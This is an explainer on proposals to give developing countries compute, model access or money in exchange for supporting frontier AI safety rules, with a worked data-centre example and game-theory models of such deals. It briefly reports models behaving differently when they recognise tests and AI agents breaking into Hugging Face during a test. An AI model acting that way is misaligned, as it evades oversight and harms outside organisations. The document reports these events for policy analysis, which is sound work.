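# Benefit-sharing offers in exchange for developing-country support for frontier AI safety rules

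## What is offered, what is asked, and why it matters

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have rich countries or AI companies give developing countries computing power, access to AI models, training or money in exchange for their support for safety rules for the most capable AI systems. Developing countries here are those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, which for 2023 meant a national income of $14,005 or less per person. Most of them negotiate together at the United Nations as the Group of 77.

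"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which can write, program, analyse data and do many other tasks. Very few organisations can build them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 to assess AI's capabilities and risks, reports 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The United States held 75% of the computing power, or "compute" (mainly specialised chips in data centres), in the 500 largest known AI clusters, while China held 15% and all other countries 10%. Private firms built 91% of the notable models, so they also make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

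Two sets of meetings come up throughout this subject. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every government. According to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), nearly 170 states attended the July 2026 meeting in Geneva, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. The AI summits are a separate series that governments have hosted at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in India (February 2026).

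A typical developing country has no frontier AI developer to regulate, so its signature on safety rules does not directly change what frontier developers do. Why others would offer it benefits for signing depends on what the rules require and what the country can do about them.

### The safety rules

Frontier safety rules target severe harms, such as AI help with a biological weapon or a system that its operators can no longer control. Most consist mainly of evaluations, thresholds and incident reporting.

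An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. Benchmarks score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Harmful-capability evaluations check for dangerous skills, such as the ability to aid a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack the model to find failures that a fixed test would miss. None of these can prove a model safe, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A developing country that endorses evaluations today is also endorsing tests that others will run. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise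 to assess a frontier model.

A threshold is a level of capability or compute above which extra duties apply. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, written as "if-then commitments". In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, limits deployment and adds real-time monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated documents containing such commitments in 2025, and the duties vary a lot. At its highest level, OpenAI was required to halt development until safeguards caught up, while NVIDIA was required to get a committee's approval for a detailed risk assessment. Each company set its own levels, and no outside body checked them.

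A compute threshold is cruder but easier to verify. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with at least 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training (McKay, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). Compute is only a stand-in for danger, though, and a developer with a more efficient method can reach the same capability with fewer operations.

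Incident reporting requires developers to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong. Under SB 53 they have fifteen days, or twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Reportable events include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Events in summer 2026 showed the need for such a duty. Between May and July, AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI had started. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the UN panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had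 come together in a real system. The victim was a separate organisation, and people outside the developer may well be the first to see the next such event too.

### The benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social gains, and sorts these efforts by what is transferred.

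*Development resources* are the inputs to AI: compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. For instance, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local organisations that build AI services, as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. These inputs depend on each other. Chips do little for a country without engineers. Internet access is also limited, with only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa online in 2023.

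*Access to systems* means the use of finished models, through an application, through an interface that lets other software call the model, or through open weights (model files that anyone can download and run). The Export-Import Bank of the United States has financed purchases of American AI technology by low- and middle-income countries. It authorised nearly $8 million for these purchases between January 2020 and September 2023, less than 1% of the $1 billion that Dennis and colleagues think a leading developer may spend on compute for one training run by 2027. Price is a barrier to access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries.

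*Financial proceeds* are a share of the money that AI earns. The best-known design, the 2019 Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits above some very high level, perhaps a noticeable fraction of world output. The promise costs companies little to make early, while the windfall is unlikely. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, the only company with a binding structure of this kind was OpenAI, whose capped-profit model was similar in spirit, and it was reportedly planning to abandon that model.

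In a bargain over safety, whether the provider can withdraw a benefit and how the benefit affects risk matter more than its category. A provider can cut off cloud computing at any time but cannot revoke a model that a country has already downloaded, so open weights work well as a gift but poorly in exchange for a promise that has to last. Some benefits also increase risk. Compute and training know-how could create new developers near the frontier, which adds to the number of actors the rules must cover, and open weights let users remove safeguards. Money is safer, though a government can spend it on chips.

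### What a country without a frontier developer can contribute

The value of a country's support depends heavily on whether frontier training stays where it is. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $10 million in four years. A country that trained the cheaper model would be behind the frontier by then, but it would still have whatever dangerous abilities the $1 billion model had. Early experiments with decentralised training, which splits the work across many sites, also suggest that training could spread. If it does, some contributions that look trivial now will become important.

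A country with no AI industry gives up almost nothing by voting for frontier AI safety rules or signing them, and today its support does almost nothing for anyone's safety. The states that sponsor the rules gain, since they can present their text as the world's. They have a stronger reason to want a signature now, while the country has no AI industry to protect. Dennis and colleagues expect states to avoid or circumvent agreements that they think would hold back a domestic AI industry, and a country with no such industry has the least to lose by joining. If AI training spreads to more countries, an early signature on a binding treaty could hold a government to rules that it would by then prefer to refuse. A vote for a UN General Assembly resolution would not, because such resolutions are not binding.

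Through domestic law, a government can require test results or safeguards from any company that sells AI in its market, which benefits its own residents most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as a scam in an East African language that runs on mobile money. Foreign regulators are unlikely to look for these problems. The effect on severe global risk is small for now, because few developers would redesign a frontier model for one small market. Once a country has a developer on its territory, its law may be the only one that can compel that developer to act.

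**Control of chips and data centres.** This already matters for a few countries. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Dennis and colleagues point out that it needs other states to make the restrictions work. They name Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all of them rich. A developing country with a large chip trade or big data centres could add checks on resale, or require cloud companies to examine whether customers are training high-risk models on local machines. The exporting state gains the most, in strategic advantage as well as safety, so a recipient may reasonably feel it is being asked to take sides. Most developing countries have too few advanced chips for such controls to affect risk much today. The controls would matter far more if training spread, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count.

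**Refusal to host developers who are avoiding rules elsewhere.** Bengio and colleagues list regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to escape stricter rules, among the problems that countries cannot easily solve alone. A refusal benefits states with strict rules, and it protects companies that follow those rules from rivals with lower costs. The threat is mostly hypothetical at present, because a frontier developer that left the United States or China would leave most of the world's AI compute behind. If training became cheap, refusal would probably be the most valuable item on the list, because one willing host could undo the restraint of all the others. For the same reason, it would be the hardest to secure, since the last country to agree could ask for almost anything in return.

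Incident reports are useful now, whether or not model training spreads to more countries. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and harm can appear far from where a company built the model. An early warning would help developers, regulators in frontier states and other countries facing the same attack. There is precedent for accepting reports from outsiders, since SB 53 already lets members of the public report serious incidents, according to the statute text at Counsel Stack. However, a country without a developer can see only harms from use, not a model misbehaving inside a company's own systems, and it needs trained staff to recognise an AI incident. If model training spread to such a country, its reports would be more valuable because they could also cover accidents in development.

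Developing countries' support would give the rules legitimacy, since rules that a few rich states write among themselves are easy for others to dismiss. The same UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments grant political legitimacy to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of different national contexts. That legitimacy would benefit the states and companies that want their rules to count as global. Its effect on risk is indirect now and would grow with the number of governments that had to enforce the rules. But neither responsiveness nor representation is a payment, so a provider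 that offers compute can probably win a country's vote more easily than it can convince the country that the rules are fair.

### The exchange and the disputes over it

A provider, which may be a state or a company, offers compute, access, training or money on the condition that the recipient agrees to some of the contributions above. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to the "grand bargain" over nuclear technology, in which states gained help with peaceful uses while accepting limits on dangerous ones. The conditions are meant to solve a collective action problem. All states may be safer if everyone follows common standards, but each has a reason to leave the burden to others. On present evidence, the provider would get incident reports, help with chips from a few well-placed countries, and some protection if many more countries become able to train dangerous models.

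People disagree about whether developing countries need an incentive to support frontier AI safety rules. The UN panel judges the global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has fewer means of coping, which gives its governments a reason to want the rules anyway. The benefits offered may also be worth little to them. Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing could prove redundant if markets spread AI without it, and they note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models. But they calculate that, at early 2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though those prices were falling fast. Even a government that welcomes limits on American laboratories may want compensation for inspecting its own data centres.

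Providers may not deliver what they promise. Dennis and colleagues point to the UN target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, which only five of 31 donors exceeded in 2023. A recipient that had built public services around promised AI help could end up worse off than if it had been promised nothing. Dennis and colleagues also expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, so a provider would be most tempted to default when the benefit was most valuable. Providers are more likely to keep delivering benefits that also earn them money, as when a cloud company wants customers in Lagos or Jakarta.

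The last dispute is about fairness. Supporters see a trade in which one side offers technology, the other offers territory, information and consent, and both want fewer disasters. Critics see a handful of states using their control of a necessary technology to make others obey. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", and Dennis and colleagues worry about terms that would ban a recipient from developing competing models or tie it to one company's cloud. Whether the offer is coercive depends largely on what a country loses by refusing. "Coercion" seems too strong a word if the country only forgoes something extra, but it fits if the country's hospitals and tax offices already run on the provider's systems and would lose them.

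## Proposals that tie AI benefits to safety commitments

The proposals researchers have published since 2023 differ widely in what a country would lose by refusing. Some would shut it out of export markets or chip supplies. Others would not penalize it but would give extra benefits to countries that join, and a few would help countries whether or not they accept any safety rules. No government has adopted any of these proposals, and some are sketches that leave open who would check compliance.

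### Penalties for staying out

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries if they write agreed minimum standards into their own law and show that they can enforce them. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where an international body audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and other states can turn away flights from a state that supervises them badly.

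The proposed standards are based on three licences: one for models trained with more than a set number of operations, for example 10^24; one for companies that train models with large amounts of compute; and one for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 data-centre-grade chips. Operators of these data centres would account for every such chip they bought, protect models from theft, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

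Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips, models and other AI products. In the stronger version of the plan, a state is certified only if its own law contains these bans. States normally prefer to leave the work of punishing rule-breakers to others. Here the bans would already be law in every member state, and a government that wanted leniency would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues concede that if a state with a large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

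The plan contains two versions of the import ban, and the harm to a country with no AI developer depends on which one is used. The narrow version requires the AI behind a product to have been trained in a certified country. The broad version requires the product's whole supply chain to be in certified countries. If Bangladesh had no certificate, accounting software that a Dhaka firm built on an American model would meet the first requirement but not the second. The narrow version would therefore barely affect most developing countries, while the broad one could block their software exports.

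The main benefit for members would be keeping access to trade they already have. The new organisation could also help a state that has no AI regulator by monitoring companies on its behalf, while the state kept the power to impose penalties. Trager and colleagues cite a precedent in the Kyrgyz Republic, which received on-site training from Georgian, Turkish, Ukrainian and American experts after an aviation audit in 2016. But they expect countries with leading laboratories to supervise those laboratories themselves, so that secrets do not leak to international staff. A poorer member might therefore open its data centre to foreign monitors while the United States inspected its own companies.

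Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, limited the penalty for noncompliance to chips. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI, check that countries and companies followed them, and promote access, for instance by helping with skills and computing infrastructure. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could ask for a new assessment.

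Belfield chose chips because few companies can make them and because they age fast. A country that hoarded chips before breaking the rules would fall behind within a few years at most. The restriction would also not affect ordinary computing, since by Belfield's figures the restricted chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. The plan assumes that capability will keep depending on huge amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that the penalty would be much weaker if better algorithms or decentralised training changed that.

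Belfield also accepts that such an agreement could look like an unfair division between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not, and expects large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. This argument works for countries that exporters already block, but for a country that can buy chips freely, certification would be a new condition on something it already had, and hardly a reward.

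American policy has changed since Belfield wrote. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers with different limits on chip purchases, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended replacing it with a revised tier system that would treat partners such as India better and use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". This leverage mostly serves competition with China. A swing state could meet every US demand on smuggling without adopting any rules on evaluations or incident reports.

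Newer treaty drafts focus on controlling AI development and go further than either design. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), parties would register their clusters of AI chips within 120 days, keep them in few enough places for inspectors to monitor, and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could order a pause in development. Its review excludes global inequality.

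### Rewards for joining

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes sharing AI's benefits central to its proposal. The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The United States and its democratic allies would lead, but most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

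The benefits would come as a menu because countries have different needs. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity (computing power reserved for running models), training for local institutions, and cash. Recipient states would lead in identifying which commitments they find attractive. A central organisation would inspect members, members would review each other, and influential states would use their own intelligence services to detect violations. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

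This proposal also includes a penalty, but members would first receive something they did not have. O'Keefe describes the benefits partly as compensation for the burden of regulation. That burden is light for a country without an AI industry, and the commitment on non-members is probably a heavier one. A government might have to refuse cloud services or chip resales to a neighbour, or to a Chinese company that was also offering to build the country's telephone network. O'Keefe thinks the benefits need to be ambitious because they would compete with Chinese technology aid that carries fewer restrictions. Their funding is uncertain, and O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have long had trouble with funding.

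Dennis and colleagues build on this idea, suggesting that the United States could propose a coalition whose members commit to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk frontier models away from non-members. Access to benefits would depend on participation. They treat this as one of several uses of benefit sharing and leave inspectors and penalties for later negotiation.

They also set out five challenges. Markets may spread AI anyway, making sharing unnecessary. The parties' competing interests may make sharing unworkable. Sharing may increase risks by widening access to dangerous systems. Leading states may hold back the most useful resources for strategic reasons, and powerful states may use the benefits to coerce weaker ones.

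A provider that wants to attach conditions to a benefit faces two conflicting problems. If a country can get the same benefit on the open market, threatening to withhold it achieves nothing (the redundancy problem). If the country cannot get it elsewhere, the threat works, and works best once the country relies on the benefit (the coercion problem). No choice of benefit avoids both problems completely, though cash and one-off training seem safer than services a government needs every day.

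Dennis and colleagues suggest starting now with low-risk benefits, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming, and working out larger exchanges in a dedicated forum that includes the recipients. This would help people sooner, but it would leave providers with less to offer when they later ask countries to sign safety commitments.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, covers two reasons for Washington to share money or monitored access to advanced models: to draw states into a coalition on safe AI development, and to secure the American lead in AI, which would leave more time for safety work. Under the second, a recipient would be agreeing to something quite different, since it would be helping to preserve one country's advantage. The essay also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, but describes the line between them as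 fuzzy. Providing a national training cluster would do both, because the same chips can earn money and build strategic capability.

### Sharing without a condition

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) proposed that the UN's Global Dialogue work towards a single roadmap with six annexes. Under the first annex, the UN's scientific panel and national regulators would together develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers disclose. The third annex would support regional computing hubs, shared access to compute, datasets in many languages, and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme.

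The two annexes would belong to one instrument, but nothing in their description makes compute or money depend on accepting the evaluations. Developing countries could still seek a trade during the negotiation by withholding support for the evaluation annex until rich countries put money into the fund. The recipients would then be setting the conditions.

The plan has practical weaknesses. Contributions to the fund would be voluntary, and the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss and exchange views, but the roadmap would need a negotiated text within 24 months.

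Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities "under conditions of safety" and includes prerequisites that recipient countries would need to meet to be ready. These conditions seem intended mainly to limit what providers share and when, and less to persuade countries to sign an agreement. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), two members of the same team, stress that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread, so even a framework built on fairness would probably have to work around that rivalry.

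The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is based on the view that all countries should have equal chances to develop and use AI, and it calls for a safety system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the Trager plan.

The report attacks export controls, the tool that Trager and Belfield rely on. It says the controls have failed to stop the spread of AI and leave other countries less able and less willing to take part in governing it. If this is right, a design that punishes non-members would drive away the governments it needs. Belfield judges instead that the chip controls have mostly limited China's access, with only minor smuggling. Chinese firms that contributed to the report, such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, have an obvious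 interest in ending the controls. Still, it is plausible that the controls make other countries less willing to take part, though neither side offers much evidence on how third countries have reacted.

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | What members receive | What they accept | Who checks | Breach or refusal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Open trade in AI goods, monitoring help | Licences for models, firms and data centres | New International AI Organization | Loss of certificate and markets, possibly chips | Penalty |
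| O'Keefe, July 2024 | Menu of model access, inference capacity, training or cash | Frontier safety law, controls on supply to non-members | Central inspectors and other members | Expulsion, loss of frontier hardware and software | Reward, with a penalty behind it |
| Belfield, September 2024 | Advanced chip imports, some capacity-building | Agreed safeguards, chip tracking | New International AI Agency | No large chip imports until a new assessment | Penalty, with some reward |
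| Dennis and colleagues, 2025 | Development resources, model access or money | Participation in safety agreements | Left open | Left open | Reward |
| World Internet Conference, 2025 | Equal chances to develop and use AI | A UN-centred safety system | UN-centred institutions | Rejects export controls as a tool | Access as a principle |
| Adan and colleagues, 2025 | Money, technology, capacity-building | Limits on dangerous capabilities | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | Sharing within safety limits |
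| Camelli and de Mooij, 2026 | Computing hubs, datasets, voluntary fund | No condition on access | UN panel and regulators develop the tests | No loss of access | Unconditional |

### One data centre under two designs

An imaginary lower-middle-income country has no AI developer and plans to build one data centre with 2,000 advanced chips. Its government wants to use some of the chips for public services and rent the rest to local companies.

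The compute threshold that negotiators choose determines whether the rules would cover models the country could train at its own site or, in practice, only models trained abroad. If each of the site's 2,000 chips performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the site would deliver 8 × 10^17 operations a second. It would reach Trager's example threshold of 10^24 operations in about two weeks and the 10^26 in California's SB 53 in about four years. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds as low as 10^21, which the site would pass in 21 minutes.

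Under the Trager design, the country would pass a licensing law. The data centre's 2,000 chips would exceed the example limit of 1,000, so its operator would need a licence and would have to track chips and large customers. A local university would have to send the regulator details before training a model using 10^24 operations, only about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. If the country had no qualified regulator, it could ask the international organisation to do the technical monitoring. In the stronger version, the country would also ban AI products from uncertified countries, perhaps including a cheap supplier.

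In return, the country would get a certificate that would protect its exports and make it eligible to buy more chips with its own money. An exporting state could still refuse to sell them for other reasons. If the country let an unlicensed developer use the site and took no action, it could lose the certificate, and with it some export markets and access to the next generation of chips.

Under Chips for Peace, a developing country planning a data centre would adopt safety rules for any frontier system that companies developed or deployed on its territory, monitor the data centre, and accept inspections and peer reviews. It would also have to stop the data centre from serving customers in non-member countries who were trying to build high-risk models. From the benefits offered in return, it might choose subsidised access to a frontier model for its ministries and help adapting that model to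 local languages. It might also take dedicated inference capacity, which could perhaps allow it to build a smaller data centre.

This is the better offer on paper, though it depends on rich members paying for it every year. It also gives the country more to lose, because the ministries' subsidised model could stop working the day the country was expelled, while the 2,000 chips would keep running until they were out of date. A cautious government might take the training and the cash first and keep a second supplier for essential services.

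### Whether sharing spreads dangerous capabilities

The most common safety objection to these proposals is that sharing AI could spread the capabilities that the rules are supposed to contain. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to compute and other development resources could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Technology transfer could also encourage racing, because a state that thought it was too far behind to compete may start competing if it receives enough technology to have a real chance. Sharing money instead reduces the incentive to race, because a state that expects a share of the proceeds loses less by staying out.

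In O'Keefe's version of the objection, a recipient could join a conditional deal, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Benefit sharing therefore has to be useful to recipients and still safe if they break the agreement. O'Keefe thinks the whole plan may depend on finding technical and political tools that achieve both.

The objection is much stronger for some benefits than for others. A broadband connection or a crop-disease application adds very little danger. The imaginary country's 2,000 chips also pose little threat today, but if training methods became a hundred times more efficient, two weeks of training at the same site would achieve what 10^26 operations achieve now. The objection is strongest for model weights, because nobody can take them back once they are shared.

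One reply is to offer hosted access instead of weights. The provider runs the model on its own servers and the recipient sends requests over the internet, so the provider can filter dangerous requests and close abusive accounts. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing access relatively tractable, as long as someone governs it carefully. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that the benefits and risks depend heavily on what kind of access people get and who gets it, and that decision-makers do not yet understand these effects well.

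Hosted access reduces the proliferation risk but makes the recipient more dependent, since a provider that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a finance ministry. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended supporting AI applications abroad partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning countries' own capacity to train leading models. A government that mainly wants better services may be happy with that arrangement, but one that wants its own AI industry would see it as the restriction it was trying to avoid.

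Another reply is staged release, in which providers would share a model with a few users first, then more widely as tests and experience showed that it was safe enough. The closest of these proposals is Belfield's "release gate", where regulators would review independent tests before allowing a high-risk model onto the market, and could demand more tests or stronger safeguards first. If this were applied to benefit sharing, recipients would get a model only after it had passed the gate. This is a sensible precaution, but it is less valuable if a similar model is already free to download. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the best open models were fairly close to the best closed ones. A long wait would also look bad to recipients if companies in rich countries were already using the model.

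The third reply is to share compute that someone can monitor. Belfield describes chips that respond to a coded signal. The response time shows roughly how far away a chip is, which would reveal if it had been smuggled. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) covers chips that need regular authorisation to keep working. Exporters could also supply chips that run models well but train them badly. This could suit a developing country, which may mostly want to run models, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such chips may need further work to make them inefficient enough at training.

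If a chip needs a provider's permission to run, that provider can shut off infrastructure in another country. Belfield mentions dividing this power by requiring several parties to approve a frontier training run before chips could start it. If a developing country were one of those parties, it could veto training in the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version in which most AI chips would automatically enforce an agreed set of rules that no single state could rewrite. A member that wanted to leave would have to make or buy chips without the feature, which could take years and give the others time to react. Most of the world's AI compute might then need no tracking or inspection. A country with one data centre would probably find this the most attractive form of monitoring,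 because the same limits would apply to the provider's chips as to its own. The chip-producing states would have to accept the rules themselves first.

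## What bargaining theory says about such trades

These designs work only if a developing country finds the offer worth accepting and the provider keeps funding it. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers simple conditions for both. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI deal. The arithmetic shows which factors matter and how they trade off, but it cannot predict what Kenya or Vietnam would do.

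### When a country would join

Suppose a provider promises a benefit worth B to the recipient, for instance subsidised computing power. The recipient has two reasons to count it for less than B. The provider may never deliver, so let p be the chance that it does. The recipient could also buy or download part of the benefit without joining anything, so let λ be the share it can get that way. On average, joining then adds p(1−λ)B. Joining may also make the country safer, by an amount s. On the other side are the cost of complying with the safety rules, c, and the value of any rival offer that the country gives up by joining, r. The country gains from joining if

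p(1−λ)B + s > c + r

Take B = 100, λ = 0.6, s = 5 and c = 20. The part of the benefit that the country cannot get elsewhere is worth 40. Suppose first that there is no rival offer. If p is 0.3, the left side is 12 + 5 = 17, which is less than 20, so the country refuses. If p is 0.8, the left side is 32 + 5 = 37, so it joins. If p is still 0.8 but joining also means losing a rival offer worth 20, the right side rises to 40 and the country refuses.

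With these numbers, the country joins when p is above 0.375, but a rival offer raises that threshold to 0.875. Doubling B has the same effect as doubling p, and announcing a bigger sum is much easier than becoming more trustworthy. But a bigger promise is more tempting to break, so p may fall as B rises.

The rival offer affects the country's decision only if joining means losing it. A government that can use Chinese cloud services and American models side by side gives up nothing by joining, so r = 0. A provider that insists on being the only supplier raises r, which makes its own safety rules harder to accept.

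Compliance costs can decide whether a small state accepts an offer. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, points out that monitoring costs are large relative to small economies and suggests that wealthier members share them. Cutting the compliance cost c from 20 to 10 helps as much as adding 31 to the promised benefit B when p = 0.8, and as much as adding 83 when p = 0.3. When recipients have little trust in the provider, making the rules cheaper to follow is therefore better than promising more, especially if the saving comes from a simpler rule, because that saving doesn't depend on the provider delivering anything.

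The safety gain s is easy to overstate, because it should include only what the country gains by joining. If the United States makes its laboratories test their models, Senegal is safer whether or not it joins.

### When a provider would keep its promise

The provider's own incentives largely determine p. Suppose the recipient complies each year, which is worth v to the provider, and the provider then decides whether to deliver that year's benefit at a cost of k. If the provider ever defaults, the recipient stops complying for good, a strategy game theorists call a "grim trigger". The provider gives next year a weight of δ relative to this year, where δ is between 0 and 1.

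A provider that always delivers earns v − k every year, which adds up to (v − k)/(1 − δ). A provider that defaults keeps v this year and gets nothing afterwards. It delivers if

(v − k)/(1 − δ) ≥ v

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives v − k ≥ v − δv, which simplifies to k ≤ δv.

Suppose a country's support is worth v = 10 a year to the provider, the promised benefits cost the provider k = 8 a year, and δ is the provider's discount factor. At δ = 0.9 the provider will pay up to 9 a year, so it delivers the benefits. Continuing the exchange is worth 20 to it, compared with 10 for defaulting. At δ = 0.7 it will pay only up to 7, so it defaults, because continuing is worth only about 6.7. The exchange earns the provider 2 a year in both cases, so a profitable deal can fail because the provider is too impatient.

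The weight δ must also reflect the chance that the exchange survives. A provider might value next year's gains at 95% of this year's but see a one-in-five chance each year that an election or a trade dispute will end the programme. Its effective δ is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is low enough that it defaults.

The derivation assumes that the recipient can withhold something each year, such as incident reports or access for data-centre inspections. This assumption fails for a vote at the United Nations, because the provider gets the whole of v at once and then loses nothing by defaulting, unless it wants more votes. Developing countries that sell a vote should therefore ask to be paid by the time they vote.

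A provider's concern for its reputation can protect a single recipient from neglect, but it does not protect any of them from a new government that cancels the whole programme. Suppose the provider has ten such deals, δ is 0.7, and all ten recipients would stop complying if it cheated one of them. Cheating one saves the provider 8 but loses it about 47 in future gains, so it keeps its word. Cheating all ten saves 80 and loses the same 47, so the provider gains by cheating.

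Smaller, more frequent instalments do help. A provider with a yearly δ of 0.7 has a monthly δ of about 0.97. If the parties split both the benefit and the compliance into monthly parts, k is still 80% of v, but that is now well under the limit, so the provider delivers. The arrangement requires the recipient to notice a missed delivery and respond within a month. It suits cash and cloud credits, which are easy to divide, much better than a data centre.

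### The problem of paying first

If the provider builds a data centre at the start, the recipient gets its main reward before it has done most of its part. If the recipient passes a licensing law and admits inspectors first, it has to hope that the chips arrive. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* explains that when both sides are free to break their promises, those promises are "cheap talk" and everyone behaves as if there were no agreement. Treaties in force are legally binding, which makes them more awkward to break, but international commitments often lack strong enforcement.

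Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a version of this problem between two states competing to develop transformative AI. Research sometimes produces discoveries and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. In the deal they studied, the state that is behind stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one the leader makes. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

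They then considered payments of money instead of shared technology. A single payment fails because the laggard can take it and go on racing. Yearly payments can also fail. The leader keeps researching, so the gap widens until the laggard would no longer bother to race and the leader has no reason to pay. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing just before the payments stopped. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still, and so on back to the first payment. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again. Yearly payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the payments then last a long time, and in some cases a cash deal works when a technology deal does not.

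A recipient therefore needs to keep something the provider will still want later. In the model this is the ability to race, which most developing countries lack. With one set of parameter values, both states accept the deal if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". A leader that fears only being overtaken would therefore offer nothing to a country dozens of discoveries behind.

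As an exception, the leader will share however large the gap is if the laggard would go on researching anyway and its accidents would do enough harm to others. This may be the best theoretical reason to pay a country far from the frontier, but it applies only if the country is already doing risky work or is about to start. If training becomes much cheaper, more countries will meet that condition.

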